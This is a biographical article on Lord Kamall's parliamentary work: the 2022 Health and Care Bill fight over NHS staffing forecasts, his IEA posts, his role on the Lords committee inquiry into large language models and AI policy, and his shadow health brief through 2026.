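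| Version | How often | Staffing figures required | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's bill | Every five years | None | None |
| Cumberlege's first amendment, March 2022 | Every two years | Independently verified | 5, 10 and 20 |
| Cumberlege's compromise, April 2022 | Every three years | Independently assessed | 5, 10 and 15 |

Cumberlege introduced the first version on 3 March. She counted seventeen speakers in support and none with reservations. Kamall replied that he had tried to close the gaps between them but was "unable to go much further at this stage". He asked her, "perhaps in vain", not to press it to a vote. She pressed it, and the government lost by 171 votes to 119. UK Parliament's *Health and Care Bill* (2022) lists Kamall among the 119. The majority included Lord Stevens of Birmingham, who had run NHS England until the previous summer, and Baroness Harding, a Conservative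 who had chaired its sister body, NHS Improvement.

Ministers relied mainly on the planned 15-year framework. The King's Fund (2022), a health research charity, called this inadequate. The framework might well include forecasts, but the bill would not oblige ministers to publish them or have them independently checked. Kamall's answer therefore did not address the amendment, whose whole purpose was to require both.

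MPs rejected the amendment, and it returned to the Lords on 5 April. Kamall asked peers to accept the Commons' decision, while Cumberlege moved her compromise. She praised his "masterful summing up" and his patience, but said she had no confidence in strategies or reports "unless they really have the figures". She reminded the House that the NHS waiting list stood at 6.1 million and was rising. Peers supported her again, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP responses to latest House of Lords vote*.

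The compromise went back to the Commons on 25 April. The BMA's *Stronger workforce planning in the Health and Care Bill* (2022) noted that a coalition of more than 100 health and care organisations was asking MPs to support it. The government won, and the Health and Care Act, which became law on 28 April 2022, requires only the five-yearly report on the system.

The government's victory lasted only until November 2022, when the new chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised independently verified staffing forecasts for the next five, ten and fifteen years. Hunt had proposed a similar requirement as a backbench MP. Kamall had left the government by then, but the promise undermines the case he had been given to defend, since ministers could evidently produce the figures when they wanted to.

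### Other arguments on the bill

Kamall and Cumberlege also disagreed about the health secretary's new power to intervene when the NHS reorganised local services. Kamall said the public held ministers responsible for the health service, so ministers should be able to act, with advice from an independent panel. Cumberlege replied that a plan for stroke services in east Kent had waited two years for the health secretary's decision, and asked how many people had died because of the delay. She wanted a three-month limit on decisions. Kamall answered that ministers might intervene where people were concerned about slow decisions, which missed her point that the health secretary had been slow.

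They made more progress on payments by drug and medical device companies. Cumberlege had led a review of harm caused by medicines and devices, which recommended that companies disclose what they paid to doctors and hospitals. Kamall introduced government amendments on this, and Cumberlege "thoroughly welcomed" them. His officials had worked with her on the wording. She also wanted the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, to run a national register of their financial interests. Kamall preferred employers to collect the information. Cumberlege eventually accepted this, but warned that employers' records were often incomplete or out of date.

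### Six weeks at the culture department

Liz Truss succeeded Johnson in September 2022, and on the 20th Kamall moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport as parliamentary under-secretary for civil society, heritage, tourism and growth. Civil society, which covers charities and community groups, suited him because he had worked with local anti-poverty projects as an MEP and had said in his first speech that he wanted to continue that work.

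He had less than six weeks to do so. Truss resigned as prime minister a month later, and Kamall left office at the end of the week in which Rishi Sunak replaced her. The government gives his last day as 28 October, while UK Parliament gives the 29th.

### Return to St Mary's and the IEA

Former ministers have to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments before taking most outside jobs. The committee raised no particular concerns about Kamall's return to work as a professor, and he resumed teaching in January 2023. He had kept the title of professor while in government but had stepped back from the work, according to the committee's *Advice Letter* (2023).

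He returned to the IEA in April 2023 as a paid, part-time academic fellow, promoting its publications and educational programmes to academics. The committee barred him from lobbying the government for the institute until two years after he left office. Its *Advice Letter* (2023) on the post also noted that, while a health minister, he had attended several IEA events and given a dinner speech on the challenges of the job. The committee accepted that he had done so in a personal capacity, although the speech was about his government role. Neither of his former departments had dealings with the IEA, and both confirmed that he had taken no decisions affecting it.

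Some online biographies still call Kamall the IEA's academic and research director, a post he left in 2021. He became its director of academic outreach in March 2024, according to the committee's *Kamall, Syed*, and the UK Parliament's register of interests now lists him as an academic consultant. He also sits, unpaid, on the institute's academic advisory council. The objection in 2020 had been that he was in charge of the institute's research. None of these posts put him back in charge of it, although his duties from 2024 included recruiting academics to write for the IEA, which was close to his old job.

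## Select committee work and the opposition front bench since 2023

Kamall had little experience of select committees when he left the government, having served on the Lords COVID-19 Committee only from June to September 2021. He then sat on the Communications and Digital Committee from 31 January 2023 to 30 January 2025, according to UK Parliament. The committee held an inquiry into AI during that time.

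### The inquiry into large language models

The inquiry concerned large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and so generate language. The committee held thirteen evidence sessions between 12 September and 28 November 2023. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, said at the first session that the inquiry would concentrate on the next three years and assess the government's White Paper on AI. In that paper, published in March, ministers had proposed that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields, with help from a central team in government.

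The committee published its report in February 2024. Peers set out its main findings in a later debate, recorded in Hansard as *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The committee thought the technology would affect society as much as the internet had. It also thought ministers were focusing too much on a narrow set of extreme dangers, and asked them for a more positive vision.

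The committee recommended making competition an explicit aim of AI policy. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British-based developer of openly available models, had told members that the digital economy relied on one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers, and that AI could become similarly concentrated. The committee also warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies influence the rules in their own favour.

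The committee doubted that existing regulators were ready for the work ministers were giving them. The regulators' technical expertise varied widely, and the central team was slow to form. The committee wanted the main regulators to have standard powers to demand information and audit AI systems, with penalties that would deter serious wrongdoing. It also called for compulsory safety tests, but only for high-risk, high-impact models.

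On copyright, the committee largely sided with writers, musicians and publishers. It concluded that the law was failing to reward creators or stop others from using their work without permission, and that "the Government has a duty to act".

The committee was calmer about the largest dangers. It thought the most immediate security risk was that LLMs would make existing crimes easier, such as cyberattacks and the production of child abuse images. It put the chance of AI threatening humanity's existence above zero but did not expect this within three years. However, it acknowledged that there were no warning indicators for a rapid, uncontrollable growth in capabilities. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, complained that the committee had given existential risk only seven of its report's 259 paragraphs. He also objected to its hope that such concerns would decline as understanding grew, arguing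 that there would be no second chance if it was wrong.

### Kamall's questions to witnesses

Kamall began the questioning about the White Paper on 17 October 2023. He declared that he had sat on a Brexit advisory panel for techUK, the technology trade association, which had sent one of the three witnesses. He then asked whether individual regulators could deal with the opportunities and risks of large language models better than a single statutory AI regulator. He added that people in both main parties were worried about who regulates the regulators, and asked to whom a "super regulator" would be accountable.

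In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day, Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI, questioned the choice Kamall had offered. He said that Britain already had regulators that worked across industries, such as the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, and that the real choice was between existing bodies and a new one. Kamall called this "a fair point".

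Katherine Holden of techUK also favoured using existing regulators, but said there were more than 95 of them and some knew much more about AI than others. She thought the central team should be independent of ministers and report almost directly to Parliament. No other witness gave Kamall as direct an answer about accountability.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was more doubtful. He saw advantages in regulating AI close to where people used it, but only if regulators had enough money and power and covered every important field. The institute's research indicated that Britain did not meet those conditions. Most regulators could deal with a company that used an LLM but not with the model's developer, whose decisions might affect every product built on it.

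Kamall asked which legislators the institute meant when it claimed that Britain had set itself a harder task than others had. Birtwistle said the comparison was with the EU, and Kamall did not pursue the point. His opening question had revealed the main weakness of the government's plan, but Baroness Harding, another Conservative member, later asked directly whether existing regulators had power over the developers.

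His second exchange was with his own party's minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, on 28 November. An official, Sam Cannicott, had said that the new AI Safety Institute's assessments of advanced models would be an important input into the government's wider work on risk. Kamall asked how officials got such inputs, and whether they "just sit there and wait" or go out and look for people they might not have thought of.

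Camrose replied that ministers had held 100 individual engagements before that month's international AI Safety Summit and would keep consulting. He conceded in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that officials might miss something, but said "their role is to make sure that they think of everything". This did not explain how they would find the people they had overlooked. Later in the session he acknowledged criticism that most of the AI companies at the summit were large, which suggests Kamall was right to ask.

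### The speech of November 2024

Peers debated the committee's report on 21 November 2024. By then Labour was in government, and Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied on its behalf. Kamall was already a shadow health minister, but he spoke mainly about the evidence he had heard as a committee member.

He began by explaining how LLMs work, mentioning his engineering degree, and gave examples of their use in finance, marketing and medicine. He then warned that they "hallucinate", producing plausible but false statements, which he blamed on errors in the source data. Such errors are only part of the explanation, because a model that predicts likely words can also combine accurate material into a false statement.

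Kamall said in 2024 that much of what people called artificial intelligence was "not yet intelligent" and was better described as machine learning. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had expressed a similar dislike of the term at the committee's first hearing. In 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

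An airline and a financial technology company had treated him badly, apparently through automated decisions, and he feared that similar mistakes in health care could kill people. Whether or not such systems were intelligent, he wanted safeguards, possibly including a person on site who could take over immediately. In the same debate, Lord Tarassenko, a director of a company that uses AI in health care, proposed training models on NHS records to suggest diagnoses and drug doses to family doctors. He described this as supporting decisions rather than making them.

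Kamall spent much of the rest of his speech reporting other people's views. Witnesses had called the EU's AI Act "prescriptive" and described American policy as driven mostly by large technology companies. They had also warned ministers against presenting AI mainly as a safety problem, and most had wanted Britain to find its own approach. Kamall also attributed the idea of compulsory safety tests to witnesses, although his own committee had recommended them.

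Kamall was particularly careful on copyright, describing both sides' arguments without choosing between them. He said AI companies compared training a model to listening to a lot of music in order to learn the blues guitar. On this view, payment was due only when a musician played a particular song, such as Jimi Hendrix's "Red House". Rights holders replied that the distinction would undermine Britain's creative industries, and they wanted to be able to check whether companies had used their work. At least one witness had doubted that such checks were technically possible. The committee's report, by contrast with Kamall, had come much closer to the rights holders' position.

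He was more willing to give his own opinion on regulation. He warned that large companies might lobby for rules that benefited them at their competitors' expense. He also said that technology usually moved ahead of the law, and that too much legislation in advance could stifle innovation. This is close to the argument for his 2009 telecoms amendments, that regulators should act only against harm they had observed. But he now added that, however libertarian a politician might be, "when things go wrong voters expect politicians and regulators to act".

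Kamall presented the choice between open and closed models as a trade-off. Open models, which other developers can obtain and adapt, may increase competition but make dangerous capabilities harder to contain. Closed models may be more secure but can give the largest companies too much power. He asked Vallance for the government's view on this and on four other subjects.

| Kamall's question | Vallance's reply |
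|---|---|
| What is the government's thinking on open and closed models, and whom is it consulting? | No direct answer |
| What is its thinking on compulsory tests for high-risk, high-impact models? | The voluntary arrangement with large companies is "the correct one" |
| How does Britain stand on data, algorithms and talent, and computing power? | A national data library will open up public data; Britain ranks third for elite AI talent; two computing clusters will expand capacity thirtyfold |
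| What is its thinking on using copyright material as training data? | A formal consultation will begin shortly |
| Will Britain follow the United States or the EU, or take an independent path? | Its approach is closer to the American one |

Kamall had called the American approach "more corporate" and European regulation "less innovative", so he evidently preferred an independent path. Vallance said his approach was closer to the American one because new legislation would apply only to the few companies developing the most advanced models. Existing regulators would continue to deal with AI in their own sectors.

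The Labour minister was less clear about safety tests. Earlier in the speech he had promised "new, binding requirements" for the same companies, but he did not say whether these would include tests. Kamall had heard much the same policy a year before from Camrose, a Conservative minister, who told the committee that the government was relying on voluntary testing and that binding requirements would probably come eventually.

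Vallance agreed with Kamall that a person should stay involved in health care decisions. He was less sympathetic to Kamall's criticism of the government for cancelling a supercomputer in Edinburgh. He said the supercomputer would have provided a different kind of computing from what AI most needed, though both kinds were important.

### Shadow health minister

Kamall became shadow minister for health and social care on 1 September 2024. His term on the board of the Department for Business and Trade had ended the day before, eight weeks after Labour took office. UK Parliament lists no end date for the shadow post, and he was still speaking for "these Benches" on 9 September 2026. He usually faces Baroness Merron, who holds the junior ministerial job he had in 2021–22.

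He has often supported the government's aims while asking how it would achieve them. When ministers presented a renewed women's health strategy in April 2026, he said its ambitions would have support from all sides, according to Hansard's *Women's Health Strategy*. According to Hansard, he also supported a backbench bill on rare cancers that year and praised the personal contributions of peers and MPs who had spoken about it.

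Kamall disagreed more clearly over the Tobacco and Vapes Bill. In late 2025 he proposed an amendment to limit where the health secretary could ban vaping. According to Parallel Parliament's *333 Lord Kamall debates involving the Department of Health and Social Care*, it would have allowed bans in England only in public playgrounds, schools and early years settings. This compromise would have protected children in places meant for them while leaving adults freer elsewhere, which fits his classical liberal views.

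Merron made a broader case for the whole bill when it finished its passage through the Lords, saying that tobacco killed around 80,000 people a year and that the law would protect future generations from nicotine addiction as well as smoking. Parallel Parliament also records that she thanked Kamall by name for his part in the debates.

In June 2026 Kamall took up a complaint from life sciences companies about a tax authority ruling that they could owe value added tax on medicines they gave patients free, often before the treatments were routinely available. On two consecutive days, he raised the companies' warning that they might stop providing these free medicines. The issue fitted his support for free markets, though patients had at least as much to lose as the companies.

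Many of his other questions that summer were requests for information. He asked whether the government had analysed which pharmacies were most likely to close, and whether it had a written plan to protect existing hospitals from extreme heat. He also pressed ministers for details of how they would achieve universal coverage by 2030 for services that help prevent repeat fractures.

Ministers' answers were sometimes thin. In July a minister confirmed that the government had not assessed whether families received enough parenting support after an autism diagnosis and held no national data on provision or waiting times. Later that month, in a discussion of acute illness among people with learning disabilities, a minister spoke about guidance, and Kamall asked what specific help the department would give areas that were performing badly.

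These were reasonable questions, but they sit awkwardly with his resistance to compulsory NHS staffing forecasts when he was a minister.

### The Health Bill and the boards he helped create

The Health Bill of 2026 would undo part of Kamall's work by abolishing NHS England, which runs the health service from day to day. His Health and Care Act had merged NHS England with NHS Improvement. On 20 May a minister told the Lords that the abolition would put more resources into the front line, and that a single patient record would improve safety, according to Westminster Brief's *King's Speech*.

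Kamall had not opposed the idea outright when the government first announced it. In Hansard's *NHS England Update* (2025), Merron noted on 19 March 2025 that he had welcomed the moves on value for money and bureaucracy. She thanked both opposition front benches for supporting the government's direction "in certain areas".

He also criticised the regional boards that his act had established. In June 2026 he recalled that many medical specialisms had asked for places on them, and that ministers had compromised to keep the boards from becoming unwieldy. In September he told the Lords that health providers complained that large hospital trusts dominated the boards and that family doctors dominated primary care, often at the expense of pharmacists and dentists. The specialists had hoped to avoid a similar problem when they asked for places in 2022.

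The bill had reached the Lords by 9 September, and UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) lists its second reading, the debate on its general principles, for 13 October. On 22 October the government revised its plans for the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates failures in patient care. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet now says the body will keep its current legal status. Kamall's act set it up as an independent body, so this part of his legislation would survive.

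The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026), prepared on 26 October for peers' detailed examination of the bill, identified several issues that still needed scrutiny and amendment.

### AI in the NHS and outside interests

Kamall has continued to speak about technology from the front bench. In a discussion of AI in prostate cancer screening on 18 June 2026, he said that Black men were around twice as likely as other men to develop the disease and to die from it, and that screening and research programmes had often included too few of them. He had welcomed the government's announcement earlier that month that Black men would be offered screening in a large trial called TRANSFORM. An AI system developed mainly on other men's scans might also work less well for Black men.

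On 22 July he asked about entrepreneurs who were not clinicians but had products that could improve health or social care. He said they had "no obvious front door to the NHS" and spent so long trying to get in that some gave up.

His outside interests overlap with this work and include Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, and GlobalNXT University, an online institution. He also has ties to the think tanks Politeia and the IEA. Startup Coalition is the most relevant to his question about entrepreneurs, because easier access to the NHS would benefit the kind of companies it represents.
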